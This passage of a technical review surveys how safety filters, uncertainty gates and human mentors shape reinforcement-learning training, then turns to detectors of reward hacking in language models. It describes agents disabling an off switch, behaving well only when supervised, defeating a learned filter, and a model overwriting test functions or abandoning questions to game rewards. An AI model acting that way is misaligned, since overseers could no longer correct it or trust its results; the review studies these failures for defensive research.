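In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) compared policies trained with and without the safety filter. They used PPO to train a simulated Crazyflie drone to follow a figure-eight path, with five random seeds per setting. Each flight lasted five seconds, with 50 decisions per second. Each step earned exp(−2d²), where d is the drone's distance in metres from its target position, so a perfect flight would earn 250. But the permitted space was 5% smaller than the path, so a perfect flight would violate the constraints.

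Standard training used neither the filter nor any penalty. Filter training made three changes at once: the filter corrected every action, the reward included the correction penalty, and every practice flight began in a state the filter could certify as safe. All policies were then tested from 100 safe starting points, with and without the filter.

| Training | Return, tested with filter | Return, tested without filter | Input rate, tested with filter |
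|---|---|---|---|
| Without filter | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 |
| Without filter, penalty of 0.1 per violation | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 |
| With filter, correction weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 |
| With filter, correction weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 |
| With filter, correction weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 |
| With filter, correction weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 |

Adding the filter after standard training lowered the return by 22 points. Some of that loss was unavoidable, because the unfiltered drone earned points by flying where it wasn't allowed. But the best policy trained with the filter earned 214.1 under the same filter, so about 14 of the 22 points were lost because the standard policy had trained without it.

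The input rate measures how abruptly the commands to the rotors change, so it roughly measures chattering. Filter training with a weight of 10 cut it by more than three quarters. For standard training, the spread in input rate (17.0) was larger than the average, so a minority of flights may have chattered badly while the rest were fairly smooth.

The second row of the table complicates the case for training with the filter. A fixed penalty for each violation recovered 10 of the 14 points, even though the policy trained without the filter. The remaining gap of about 4 points is small compared with the spread of about 14 in each return. Most of the benefit seems to come from teaching the policy where the limits are, which doesn't require a filter.

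Training with a filter can also make a policy dependent on it. With a penalty weight of 0.1 on corrections, the return fell from 212.6 to 11.2 when the filter was removed. A weight of 10 kept the average at 210.7, but the spread rose from 14 to 50, so some flights went badly wrong. Heavier penalties led to fewer constraint violations, but without the filter every policy had some, even those with the heaviest penalties. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep the filter even if they penalize corrections.

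The mismatch reduced the return more on a real drone. The task was to fly a figure-eight twice in 15 seconds, for a maximum return of 375, and each policy flew it five times with the filter on. Standard training reached a return of 263.5, and the best filter training reached 316.1, which is 20% higher. A plain violation penalty again closed most of the gap, with a return of 311.7. It also produced the smoothest flight, with an input rate of 143.8, compared with 237.3 for standard training and 199.9 for the best filter-trained policy.

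Leaving the filter out also has drawbacks during training. In simulation, the drone broke a constraint in 83% of steps under standard training and in 0.2% under filter training. The higher rate hardly matters in a simulator, but it would rule out training on real equipment. Policies trained with the filter and safe starts also reached a return of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps, though each step took about five times as long to compute.

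This filter relies on a known model of the drone and a bound on the model's error. The bound didn't cover every error, since Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues set it at 0.052 to exclude outliers and the largest error on the real drone was 0.127. An uncertainty gate instead uses a learned score with no such bound, and a policy that trains with it might find situations where the score is wrongly low. The drone experiment shows the harm from mismatch and the risk of dependence, but not whether a policy would exploit a learned score.

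### A learned filter in a competitive game

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, used a learned filter. Two simulated four-legged robots played a game in which one tried to reach a line and the other tried to stop it. A robot that fell, left the field or caused a collision lost at once. The team built the filter by training a safety controller against an opponent that tried to make the robot fail.

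They also trained policies without the filter, using four standard methods that discourage violations, and then added the filter at deployment. Each cell shows the result without the filter, then with it.

| Training method | Games won | Games without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| End the episode after a violation | 68.1% → 46.0% | 69.7% → 69.1% |
| Fixed penalty per violation | 51.4% → 41.6% | 68.9% → 76.6% |
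| Penalty that adapts to a violation budget | 63.0% → 49.5% | 67.6% → 75.7% |
| Limit on violations at each policy update | 22.3% → 30.6% | 46.9% → 71.4% |

The filter lowered the win rates of three of the four policies, even though two of those three committed fewer violations with it. It helped only the weakest policy, which had broken the rules in more than half of its games. A policy that trained with the filter won 77.5% of its games and avoided violations in 87.9%. In a symmetric version, where both robots raced to score, adding the filter changed win rates by between −4.7 and +7.4 percentage points. Wu and colleagues attribute the poor results to frequent overrides, which happened because the policies kept proposing unsafe actions.

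On the drone, a violation penalty removed most of the mismatch, but here it didn't. One likely reason is that this filter assumes a worst-case opponent, so it overrides many moves that would have ended harmlessly. A penalty for actual violations can't teach the policy to avoid those moves. Similarly, an uncertainty gate fires in unfamiliar situations whether or not they are dangerous, so penalizing accidents would do little to reduce unnecessary hand-offs.

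The policy that trained with the learned filter could have exploited the filter's mistakes, but its high safety rate gives no sign that it did. The game may have prevented this by making any violation an immediate loss. A policy is less likely to learn to avoid a gate's misses if the task reward doesn't reflect the harm they cause.

### Policies that depend on their filter

Like the drone, another system failed without the filter it had trained with. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot to reach a goal among obstacles and tested it in 1,000 random layouts. Their penalty lowered the reward when the robot approached an obstacle too fast or proposed an action that the filter had to correct.

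| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no extra penalty | not tested | 51.4% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The policy trained with only the filter did worse after the filter was removed than a policy that had never had one. Adding the penalty almost removed this dependence on the filter, but training with the penalty alone did nearly as well. Filter training mainly added safety during practice and good performance while the filter remained.

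In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) report a more extreme case. Three simulated robots had to cross a space with four obstacles. After ordinary reinforcement learning with a filter, all of them still reached their goals when the filter was removed, but 98.3% of runs included a collision.

Gadipudi and colleagues give two reasons. Because of action aliasing, the learning algorithm overestimated the value of unsafe proposals, which the filter had always corrected. The filter had also kept the robots out of near-collisions, so the policy had no experience of getting out of one. When the policy learned only from the actions the robots had carried out, the share of runs with a collision fell to 8.0%. But in a test with sixteen robots and two obstacles, every run still had a collision.

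To fill the gap, they generated artificial near-collisions, computed the filter's response to each, and trained the policy to imitate those responses. This eliminated collisions in runs with three robots and reduced them to 7% of runs with sixteen. The method relies on a filter that can answer an enormous number of queries, of which a human mentor could label only a small fraction.

Dependence matters less if the filter always stays in place. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a policy can train with a perfect filter without losing long-run performance, as long as the same filter remains at deployment. But a mentor is harder to keep in place than software, because a person's shift ends and a connection to a remote supervisor can drop.

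### When the override comes from a person

Software can override a drone many times a second, but a person first has to stop other work, understand the situation and take the controls. In the chattering example, the four overrides form three interventions, each with a switch to the mentor and a switch back. If each switch took ten seconds, the mentor would spend a minute switching for every seven steps of flight.

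Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, write the burden on a supervisor as

B = L × C + D

where L is the time per switch, C the number of switches and D the time spent in control. Ten interventions of two steps each cost 20L + 20, and two interventions of ten steps each cost 4L + 20. If a switch takes as long as 30 steps, the totals are 620 and 140, although the supervisor controls the robot for 20 steps in both cases.

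Their gate therefore uses two thresholds. It calls the supervisor when it predicts a large difference between the robot's action and the supervisor's, and returns control only once the actual difference is much smaller. This keeps the supervisor in control if the robot would immediately repeat the action that led to the call. On three simulated tasks, with a program as the supervisor, their method made 60% fewer switches than an earlier single-threshold method. It also added noise to the supervisor's actions to vary the training data, so the thresholds may not explain the whole reduction.

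Longer interventions can take more of the supervisor's time in total, as they did in Hoque and colleagues' simulated fabric-smoothing task. If a gate saves 16 switches but adds 40 steps of control, it reduces the supervisor's burden only if each switch takes longer than 2.5 steps.

*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) derives a related threshold. Let h be the cost of switching to the human and a the cost of switching to the autonomous system. In the simplest case, a human override is worthwhile only if the person's probability of choosing to intervene is at least h/(h + a). With h = 9 and a = 1, that is 90%, so the rule favours interventions by someone already closely engaged.

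A mentor, unlike a filter that only blocks, can end the cycle by steering the robot through the unfamiliar stretch and then returning control. But unless someone retrains the policy, it will need help the next time it reaches the same place.

Repeated calls also delay one another. Take the supervisor from the previous section, who spends three minutes on each hand-off. At a hand-off rate of 2%, hand-offs take up 20% of the supervisor's time. If requests arrive at random and the time per hand-off varies widely, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait as

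3 minutes × (share of time taken)/(1 − share of time taken)

The wait is 45 seconds at a hand-off rate of 2%. At 8%, the share is 80% and the wait is 12 minutes, so quadrupling hand-offs makes each robot wait sixteen times as long. Real waits would be somewhat shorter, because a waiting robot starts no new tasks. But Jiang and colleagues warn that late help can mean long stoppages or irreversible failures.

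Developers can avoid overburdening the mentor by limiting the number of calls. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) lets them choose how often control switches to the human and adjusts its thresholds to match. But if the policy keeps entering situations where it needs help, the gate can stay within that limit only by leaving more of those situations to the policy.

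## How does a policy adapt when the gate acts during training?

A policy that trains with its gate switched on learns from runs that the gate has interrupted. It may learn to avoid hand-offs, to trigger them, or to act as if there were no gate. Which of these it learns depends largely on how much reward the developers credit to the agent after a hand-off, and on whether they record the action the policy proposed or the one the system carried out.

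### A penalty that nobody wrote

Suppose a hand-off ends the practice run, and the agent earns nothing more. Let V be the return the agent expected from the flagged state onwards. Without the gate, a step into that state is worth r + γV, where r is the reward for the step and γ is the discount factor. With the gate, it is worth

r + γ × 0 = (r − γV) + γV

The effect on training is therefore the same as lowering the step's reward by γV. When γ is close to 1, the gate acts as a penalty of about V on every flagged state, although the reward contains no penalty term.

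Oh and colleagues use this effect in one of their baselines. They end a run as soon as a simulated car breaks a safety rule, which cuts off all later reward. The baseline has no other safety term, yet violations became rarer as training went on.

Unlike λu, the implied penalty doesn't grow with the uncertainty score. The agent loses the full V if the score is just above the threshold and nothing if it is just below. The implied penalty does grow with the expected return, so an exaggerated prediction of that return can't outweigh it.

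This can be an advantage. In the earlier delivery robot example, no value of λ led the robot to the shortcut, its best option. A gate with a threshold of 0.9 would, because it reduces the overrated stairs (score 1.0) and the icy path to 0 but leaves the shortcut (score 0.8) at 9. But the margin is narrow, since the robot takes the stairs at a threshold of 1.1 and stays on its usual route at 0.7.

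A gate that ends runs also brings back the selection pressure that a held-out gate avoids. In the earlier example of N harmful plans, a policy that trains in the learned model with this gate gets 0 for a harmful plan that the score catches, 10 for one that it misses, and 6 for the familiar plan. The policy therefore does harm exactly as often as with an explicit penalty. With a hundred plans, that is 63% of the time, compared with 1% for a held-out gate.

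Suppose the policy instead trains in the real environment, or in a simulator that includes the harm in the reward. A harmful plan that the gate misses then scores −5, and the policy learns to avoid it.

In tasks with negative rewards, the implied penalty becomes a bonus. Suppose a robot is 20 steps from its goal and loses 1 point per step until it arrives. V is then −20, so a hand-off that ends the run saves the robot 20 points. The robot will learn to reach an unfamiliar state as quickly as possible.

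### Credit for the mentor's work

Developers can also let the run continue under the mentor. If W is the return that training credits to the agent after a hand-off, the implied penalty is V − W, ignoring discounting.

Suppose a delivery robot earns a return of 6 by taking a familiar corridor. It estimates a return of 9 for a new corridor, but the gate fires there in 40% of runs, and the mentor then finishes the delivery with a return of 10.

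| What training credits after a hand-off | W | Implied penalty, 9 − W | Value of new corridor | Corridor the robot learns to take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the run ends | 0 | 9 | 5.4 | Familiar |
| The mentor's return | 10 | −1 | 9.4 | New |
| The mentor's return minus a charge of 5 | 5 | 4 | 7.4 | New |
| The robot's own estimate, with the mentor's steps dropped | 9 | 0 | 9.0 | New |

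If the robot gets full credit for the mentor's work, a run with a hand-off earns it 10 and a run without one earns it 9. Training then favours any behaviour that raises the uncertainty score, such as entering the corridor at an odd angle. A charge of more than 1 per hand-off removes this incentive, and a charge of more than 8.5 keeps the robot out of the new corridor. If the charge equals the real cost of the mentor's time, the corridor the robot chooses is the one the developer would want.

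Dropping the mentor's steps from the data removes the evidence about what happens in flagged states. If developers discard every run that contains a hand-off, the robot trains only on the 60% of runs that went well. If they keep the steps before the hand-off, the algorithm has to replace the rest with its own estimate of V, which no data ever correct. Sims and colleagues found the same fault at the ends of short simulated runs, where uncorrected estimates grew and the policy learned to head for the states that had them.

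### Proposed actions and executed actions

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, give a general account of how training responds to interference. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor. They then add a function

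P_A(a | π, s)

which gives the probability that the system carries out action a in state s when the policy is π. They call the result a modified-action Markov decision process. The intended policy is π, and the executed policy is whatever P_A makes of it. For a gate, the two are the same until the gate fires, and then the executed action is the mentor's. P_A can depend on the whole policy, so the model also covers gates that read a policy's internal features or test it in simulation.

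An agent can respond to the gate's interference in two ways. It can steer towards states where the gate interferes less, for instance by avoiding unfamiliar places or by disabling an off switch. Or it can propose actions that the gate will let through, for instance ones on which an ensemble happens to agree. Whether training rewards either response depends on the algorithm's objective.

| Objective | Example | How training values the next state | Steers away from the gate? | Shapes proposals to the gate? |
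|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximization | Evolution strategies | By the total reward of whole runs | Yes | Yes |
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | By the best action there, as if the system would carry it out | No | No |
| Virtual policy value | Virtual Sarsa | By the action the policy would propose there | No | No |
| Empirical policy value | Empirical Sarsa | By the action the system carries out there | Yes | No |

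Without a gate, all four lead to the same optimal policies. To see why Q-learning ignores a gate, consider the equation it solves:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ × average over next states s′ of [max over a′ of Q(s′,a′)]

Q(s,a) is the value of carrying out a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The equation doesn't contain P_A, so its solution is the same with any gate or none. The empirical policy value replaces the maximum with the average over the actions the system carries out in s′, so it includes future hand-offs. But a policy that selects actions by this value still selects the current one as if the gate would let it through.

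### A worked example

One of Langlois and Everitt's test environments is small enough to solve by hand. An agent chooses whether to do a task for real or in a simulation, and 10% of the time it ends up in the one it didn't choose. Completing the task properly earns 2 for real and 0 in simulation. Exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 3 for real and 1 in simulation. When the agent enters the real task, a supervisor checks whether its policy would exploit the flaw in the simulation. If it would, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3.

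Under Bellman optimality, exploiting is the best action in both tasks, so the real task is worth 3 and the simulation 1. The two choices are worth

- real: 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8
- simulation: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2

The agent chooses the real task and tries to exploit it. The supervisor stops the agent every time, so it actually earns 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 1 = −2.6. More training doesn't help, because the algorithm records the −3 as the value of aborting rather than as the result of proposing to exploit.

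Under the empirical policy value, exploiting still looks best within each task. But the value of entering the real task now reflects what happens there, which is an abort. The choices are worth

- real: 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 1 = −2.6
- simulation: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = 0.6

This agent therefore chooses the simulation, where nobody checks it.

Maximizing reward directly produces a third policy, which completes the task properly in the simulation and exploits the flaw outside it. This policy earns 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7, more than the 1.8 of a policy that always completes the task properly. The supervisor sees only good behaviour in the simulation and never intervenes. Langlois and Everitt compare this to a treacherous turn, in which an agent behaves well until the stakes are high.

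In their experiments, each algorithm learned the predicted policy in all 100 training runs. They consider Q-learning's policy arguably the best, although it earns the least reward, because it makes the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor. Similarly, a policy that ignores its gate triggers many hand-offs, which are at least visible, whereas a policy that has adapted may trigger few because it has learned where the gate errs.

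### The price of ignoring the gate

Langlois and Everitt also tested learning algorithms in two small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables an off switch. In the other, the agent can pick up a bottle of whisky for a small reward, after which random moves replace most of its choices. Agents trained with Q-learning or Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but took the whisky. Those trained with Empirical Sarsa or the evolution strategy disabled the switch and avoided the whisky.

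Both results have the same cause. An algorithm that ignores interference gives the agent no incentive to prevent it, even when the interference damages the agent. A policy trained this way will learn neither to fool its gate nor to stay where it is competent. It has the same mismatch that lowered the drone's return when the safety filter acted only at deployment.

Developers can change this behaviour by recording the proposed action instead of the executed one. The gate's replacement then looks like part of the environment, so Q-learning learns that a certain proposal in a certain state leads to the mentor's result, and it adapts. This works only if the gate's decision depends on nothing about the policy except its behaviour in the current state. The supervisor in the worked example doesn't meet this condition, because whether it intervenes in the real task depends on how the policy behaves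 in the simulation.

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) study interruptions that temporarily replace an agent's policy with a fixed one. They call an agent safely interruptible if it learns neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them. They prove that Q-learning already has this property and that Sarsa has it after a small change.

The proof for Q-learning requires the system to keep carrying out every action in every state. A gate that fires every time the agent reaches an unfamiliar region prevents this, so the agent's estimates there never become accurate. The proof also applies only to algorithms that store a separate value for each state and action, which excludes neural networks.

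Training with the empirical policy value may never settle. In one of Langlois and Everitt's examples, option A gives a reward of 2 and option B gives −2, and both end the run. Option C gives 1 and allows another choice. A gate replaces C with B, but only if the policy picks C with probability 1. While that probability is below 1, C is worth at least 2.8, so training pushes the policy towards C. Once it reaches 1, the gate replaces C with B and the value of C falls to 1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.8, so training pushes the policy away from C again.

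The largest gap concerns policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO, which most of the robot experiments here used. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, the simplest of these methods, on a three-armed slot machine whose arms pay 1, 0 and −1. A device mostly pulled the arms that the policy favoured least. The evolution strategy learned to favour the worst arm and earned 0.55 per pull. The other three algorithms favoured the best arm and earned −0.46. REINFORCE split its preference between the two better arms and earned −0.54, so it neither ignored the device nor adapted to it successfully. Langlois and Everitt leave an explanation to future work.

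The incentive to shape proposals has also appeared in practice. Langlois and Everitt cite a 2018 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent trained behind a learned action filter found inputs that defeated the filter.

### When training inside a filter costs nothing

Oh and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion for an ideal safety filter. They consider the largest set of states in which some policy can stay safe forever, and call an action safe if it is certain to keep the agent in that set. A perfect filter φ meets two conditions:

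1. whatever action the policy proposes, the filter's output is safe;
2. if the proposed action is already safe, the filter leaves it unchanged.

Let V be the best return achievable from a state. A policy that trains inside the filter can propose any action a, so its best option is

max over all a of [r(s, φ(s,a)) + γ × average of V(s′)]

By the first condition, the filter never produces anything but safe actions. By the second, it can produce every safe action, because the policy only has to propose it. The expression therefore equals

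max over safe a of [r(s,a) + γ × average of V(s′)]

which is the best option of a policy that knows the safety rules and obeys them. Since γ is below 1, each of these equations has only one solution for V, so the two policies can earn the same return.

For example, suppose a state has two safe actions worth 5 and 7 and an unsafe one that would earn 12. If the filter replaces the unsafe action with the one worth 7, the policy's three proposals are worth 5, 7 and 7, so the most it can earn is the value of the best safe action. Proposing the unsafe action carries no implied penalty, because the run continues after a correction and the agent keeps whatever the replacement earns.

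The theorem also requires that runs start in the safe set, that rewards are bounded, that neither the environment nor the filter changes over time, and that the same filter stays in place at deployment. Under these conditions, an algorithm that converges without the filter also converges with it, provided it still explores enough.

A learned uncertainty gate breaks both of the filter's conditions. It breaks the second when a false alarm replaces the safe action worth 7. If the gate replaces both that action and the unsafe one with the action worth 5, the policy can earn no more than 5. False alarms will be common because the gate is meant to react to unfamiliar actions, many of which are safe. The gate breaks the first condition when it lets the unsafe action through, because that action is then worth 12 and training selects it.

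The gate also changes whenever developers retrain the ensemble or recompute the threshold, and a human mentor may respond differently to the same situation on different days.

### What remains with a learned filter

The theorem does not cover imperfect filters, so how well policies behave inside them has to be tested in practice. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained policies inside a learned filter, and they acknowledge that the perfect-filter result is not guaranteed to hold for it. One network predicts the worst harm that can follow an action, and a second adjusts the policy's proposed actions until the predicted harm is acceptable. The policy itself trains with PPO on the task reward alone.

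Their first test gives the policy an incentive to exploit the filter. A point accelerates along a line and must stay within 1 unit of the centre, but the reward is highest 2 units away. The second test is a driving task from Safety Gym, a standard set of simulated safety problems.

| Variant | Return, line | Safe runs, line | Return, driving | Safe runs, driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and filter trained together | −220.6 | 100% | 19.2 | 100% |
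| New policy trained inside the finished filter | −221.1 | 99.98% | 18.5 | 100% |
| Policy not trained to adapt to the filter | −230.5 | 97.5% | 9.0 | 98.4% |
| No practice runs by the backup controller | −221.6 | 83.9% | 18.2 | 97.7% |
| Filter trained with a quarter of the safety weight | −208.2 | 0.01% | 19.0 | 95.3% |

The second row is the best test of exploitation, because the filter could not adapt to the new policy. The reward favored crossing the limit throughout training, yet the policy learned almost no way past the filter. Selection pressure did much more damage in the last row, where the filter was less accurate. On the line, almost every run crossed the limit, and the return went up.

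The third row shows the drone's result again, this time with a learned filter. In the driving task, the policy that didn't adapt earned less than half as much reward as the one that did. The fourth row shows that the filter needs suitable data too. The harm predictions became less reliable without practice runs by the backup controller, which picks the least harmful action it can find. Zhang and colleagues use those runs to train the filter but never to update the policy. A developer could also use a mentor's steps to train only the filter.

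These figures probably overstate performance somewhat, because in the main comparison Zhang and colleagues trained each method three times and evaluated the safest of three late versions. They also tested a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints that had to walk without entering protected areas. With the filter, the robot stayed out of these areas in 99.95% of runs, compared with 80.4% without it, and kept 97% of the unfiltered return.

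The filter in the robot game of Wu and colleagues was less reliable. In the symmetric version, the policy that trained inside it won 76.5% of its games, but 10% of its games included a violation. One policy that received the filter only at deployment had violations in 8.5% of its games and won 44.6%. Most of the safety therefore came from the filter itself, while training inside it made the policy better at winning. In a separate test, against a human opponent, the robot avoided violations in eight of ten rounds as attacker and nine of ten as defender. Wu and colleagues leave guarantees for imperfect filters as an open problem.

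Oh and colleagues eliminated violations in their experiments by checking each action in a simulator, a method that requires the simulator to be reliable. When their learned filter relied only on a network's estimate, it let some violations through. They then simulated each proposed action, followed by up to 100 steps of a fallback controller, and accepted the action only if the car could stop safely. With this check, there were no violations in any of five training runs on either of two tasks, and the return was at least as high as without a filter. An uncertainty gate is most useful when no such simulator is available.

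These filters also have an advantage over most uncertainty gates because they learn from recorded harm. If a policy finds a gap in a filter that is still training, the resulting violations become new training examples for the filter. An ensemble trained only to predict the next state is corrected only if its predictions in that gap are wrong and developers add the new data to its training set.

### Mentor actions as training data

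Hand-offs can change a policy even if the training algorithm doesn't account for the gate, because the gate determines whether the data for each situation contains the mentor's actions or the policy's own.

*Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues, 2026) uses an uncertainty gate while training a simulated car to cross junctions that have no traffic lights. The gate fires when the epistemic or the aleatoric uncertainty exceeds a set percentile of its recent values. Control then passes to a mentor, a rule-based driver that knows the position of every vehicle. In the best version, the mentor drives for five steps, and then the gate stays off for five.

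All steps go into one store of experience, and the mentor's steps earn the same reward as the car's own would. Some methods instead give the mentor's actions artificially high rewards, which assumes the mentor is always right. The learning algorithm is related to Q-learning, so by Langlois and Everitt's analysis it should have little tendency to seek or avoid the mentor. The table shows success rates in tests without the mentor. The advice budget is the share of training during which the car can receive help.

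| Training | Success in dense traffic | Success in the densest traffic |
|---|---|---|
| No mentor | 67.0% | 55.3% |
| Mentor for one step at a time, 50% budget | 67.3% | 52.7% |
| Mentor for five steps, 25% budget | 69.4% | 57.7% |
| Mentor for five steps, 50% budget | 73.5% | 60.7% |
| Mentor for five steps, 75% budget | 64.2% | 47.1% |

The mentor helped only when it took over for several steps, perhaps because a single step doesn't show a whole manoeuvre. With a budget of 75%, the car did worse than one trained without a mentor. The gains at 50% are modest compared with the spread between runs, often about five percentage points, and each setting had only three training runs. The drop from 50% to 75% in the densest traffic is clearer.

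Abouelazm and colleagues argue that the share of mentor data falls by itself as the car grows more confident, but their threshold only partly supports this. If the gate fires above the 90th percentile of recent uncertainty scores, for example, it fires on fewer than 10% of steps while the scores are falling. Once the scores level off, the rate returns to about 10%, however competent the car has become. After that, only the budget and the pauses between interventions limit the mentor's share.

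### When the mentor's data mislead the policy

In *When (and How) to Trust the Expert*, Berthelot, Preux and Akrour (2026) compared five ways of using an existing controller as a mentor during training. They trained each method 50 or 100 times on each of four simulated control tasks. No method was best on all four tasks.

One method carries out either the mentor's action or the policy's, whichever has the higher estimated value. When it carries out the mentor's action, it gathers no new evidence about the action the policy proposed, yet the policy keeps training on that proposal's estimated value. Berthelot and colleagues call this a critic blind spot. An uncertainty gate that always fires in the same region would create one too.

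The blind spot slightly reduced the return in a task with four water tanks, where the mentor was already nearly as good as a trained policy. The return was 239, compared with 243 for training without a mentor. In a second task with a good mentor, the method did no worse than training without one.

The potential loss of return is larger in a task where an aircraft has to fly in a circle. When Berthelot and colleagues replaced the fixed rule with a random choice that favours the better-rated action, the return after 300,000 steps rose from 2,293 to 6,109, because the policy could test some of its own actions everywhere. Keeping the fixed rule but marking down actions on which the value estimates disagreed raised the return to 5,468. Random choices let the policy act in situations where the gate would normally stop it, so they are much easier to justify in a simulator than on real equipment.

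The choice of which action to record at each hand-off also matters. When Berthelot and colleagues stored the policy's proposed action instead of the executed one, the return in the water-tank task fell from about 240 to 210. Under the perfect-filter theorem, developers can store proposals because a perfect filter always responds to the same proposal in the same way. In this system, the response was random and changed during training, so the policy's proposals received credit for results the mentor had produced.

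The most fragile method lets the mentor control the start of training and then gives the policy permanent control. With a well-tuned mentor, it achieved the highest return in the aircraft task, 9,651, compared with 4,766 for the mentor alone and −6,099 for training without a mentor. But when Berthelot and colleagues deliberately mistuned the mentor, the return fell to −6,590. The abstract describes this as a fault at deployment, although the experiment changed the controller that supplied the training data.

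This problem, called buffer poisoning, arises because the early data reflect the bad mentor and the policy has to learn from them without further help. The random-choice method, which consults the mentor throughout training, also did badly with the mistuned mentor, but less so, at −4,745. The runs with the mistuned mentor were shorter than those with a good one, so part of the decline may be due to less training. In a running task, however, the early hand-over method also lost most of its return when the mentor was mistuned, and no other method that used a mentor had a comparable drop.

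Here the mentor's mistakes did their damage through the training data, before deployment. A gate doesn't protect against this, even if it hands over control at the right moments. Developers can reduce the risk by first testing the mentor alone, especially in the unfamiliar situations where the gate will hand over control most often.

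## What happens when a detector's verdict enters the training of a language model?

Language-model developers often have detectors, programs that flag unwanted behaviour, and must decide whether to use their verdicts in training. Most detectors in this section's experiments flag cheating or lying rather than uncertainty, and a model can cheat in familiar situations. The experiments are still relevant to uncertainty because training puts the same kind of selection pressure on any score that affects the reward. Some of them also keep the task and the detector fixed and change only how the verdict enters training, which experiments on uncertainty rarely do.

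*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes an experiment that did involve uncertainty itself. A small language model had to state its confidence in each answer and earned more reward when its confidence matched its accuracy. Under one version of the reward, the model learned to give up on some questions. In one example, it made no real attempt to answer in six of its eight responses. Giving up can earn more reward because a non-answer with a stated confidence of zero is perfectly calibrated and has no squared error, while an honest guess that is right 40% of the time, with a stated confidence of 40%, still has an average squared error of 0.24.

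### Penalizing or screening out flagged answers

In *Steering RL Training*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) compared ways to stop a model from cheating on programming problems. They trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, and rewarded it when its program passed a set of tests. A loophole in the task let a program replace the function that ran the tests, and so pass with a wrong solution. Researchers call this kind of exploit reward hacking. The prompt mentioned the function's name but not the loophole.

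Before training, the model tried to cheat in 0.09% of its answers. When it was trained without any intervention, it found the loophole within about 100 steps in every run. After 200 steps, it cheated on 79% of test problems.

The training algorithm, GRPO, generates 16 answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A detector's verdict can enter this process in two ways. A penalty subtracts points from a flagged answer, here as many as a correct solution receives. Screening leaves the flagged answer out of the update.

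Suppose passing the tests earns 3 points and correct formatting earns 0.5, and a group has only four answers. The table shows how far each answer's score is above or below the group's average.

| Answer | Reward | No intervention | Penalty of 3 | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.5 | +1.5 | +2.25 | +2.0 |
| Cheat, flagged | 3.5 | +1.5 | −0.75 | left out |
| Wrong | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.75 | −1.0 |
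| Wrong | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.75 | −1.0 |

The penalty pushes the model away from flagged cheats, whereas screening only stops rewarding them. A cheat that the detector misses earns the full 3.5 points under either method.

With a perfect detector, which used the real test results, the penalty reduced cheating to about 0% and screening reduced it to 0.9%. Both groups of models also solved more problems than models trained without the loophole.

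The results with imperfect detectors were harder to interpret. One detector was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. It was right only 80% of the time during training, yet there was no cheating after training with the probe as a penalty. The team also simulated a 90%-accurate detector by randomly flipping a tenth of the correct verdicts. The models trained with that penalty cheated 15% of the time on average.

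Each setting had only three runs, too few to conclude that the less accurate detector was better. Most runs either avoided cheating or ended with a cheating rate of 40% to 60%, and the 15% average came from a single bad run. If each run had a one-in-three chance of going wrong with either detector, all three would still go well 30% of the time.

Across all detectors, four screening runs ended with more than 20% cheating, compared with one penalty run. At equal detector accuracy, screening reduced programming ability by about 2.3 percentage points less than the penalty did. Penalizing sound code by mistake pushes the model away from writing it, whereas screening it out by mistake only wastes an answer. But too much screening can be counterproductive. In one run, the probe removed over half of the answers, and the cheats it missed then dominated the updates.

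In runs that ended in cheating, detector accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points between the start and end of training. In the other runs it fell only slightly or rose. *Steering RL Training* cautions that there were too few runs to attribute the drop to evasion.

### What more runs revealed

A follow-up by Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, used ten runs per setting and trained twice as long on the programming task. This time, screening with a perfect detector failed in four of ten runs. If the true failure rate is 40%, there was a 22% chance that none of the earlier experiment's three runs would fail.

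Screening failed because the detector flagged only answers that passed by cheating. Answers that replaced the tests but also solved the problem stayed in training and earned full reward, which reinforced replacing the tests. A detector can therefore classify every answer correctly by its definition and still let a closely related behaviour spread.

The follow-up also helps to explain why the earlier probe worked, since that probe had learned from examples of this particular loophole. When Wong and colleagues instead used a probe trained on general examples of deception, most penalty runs ended in cheating. Probes trained on the loophole again suppressed cheating, but these runs used easier problems, which make cheating less common on their own.

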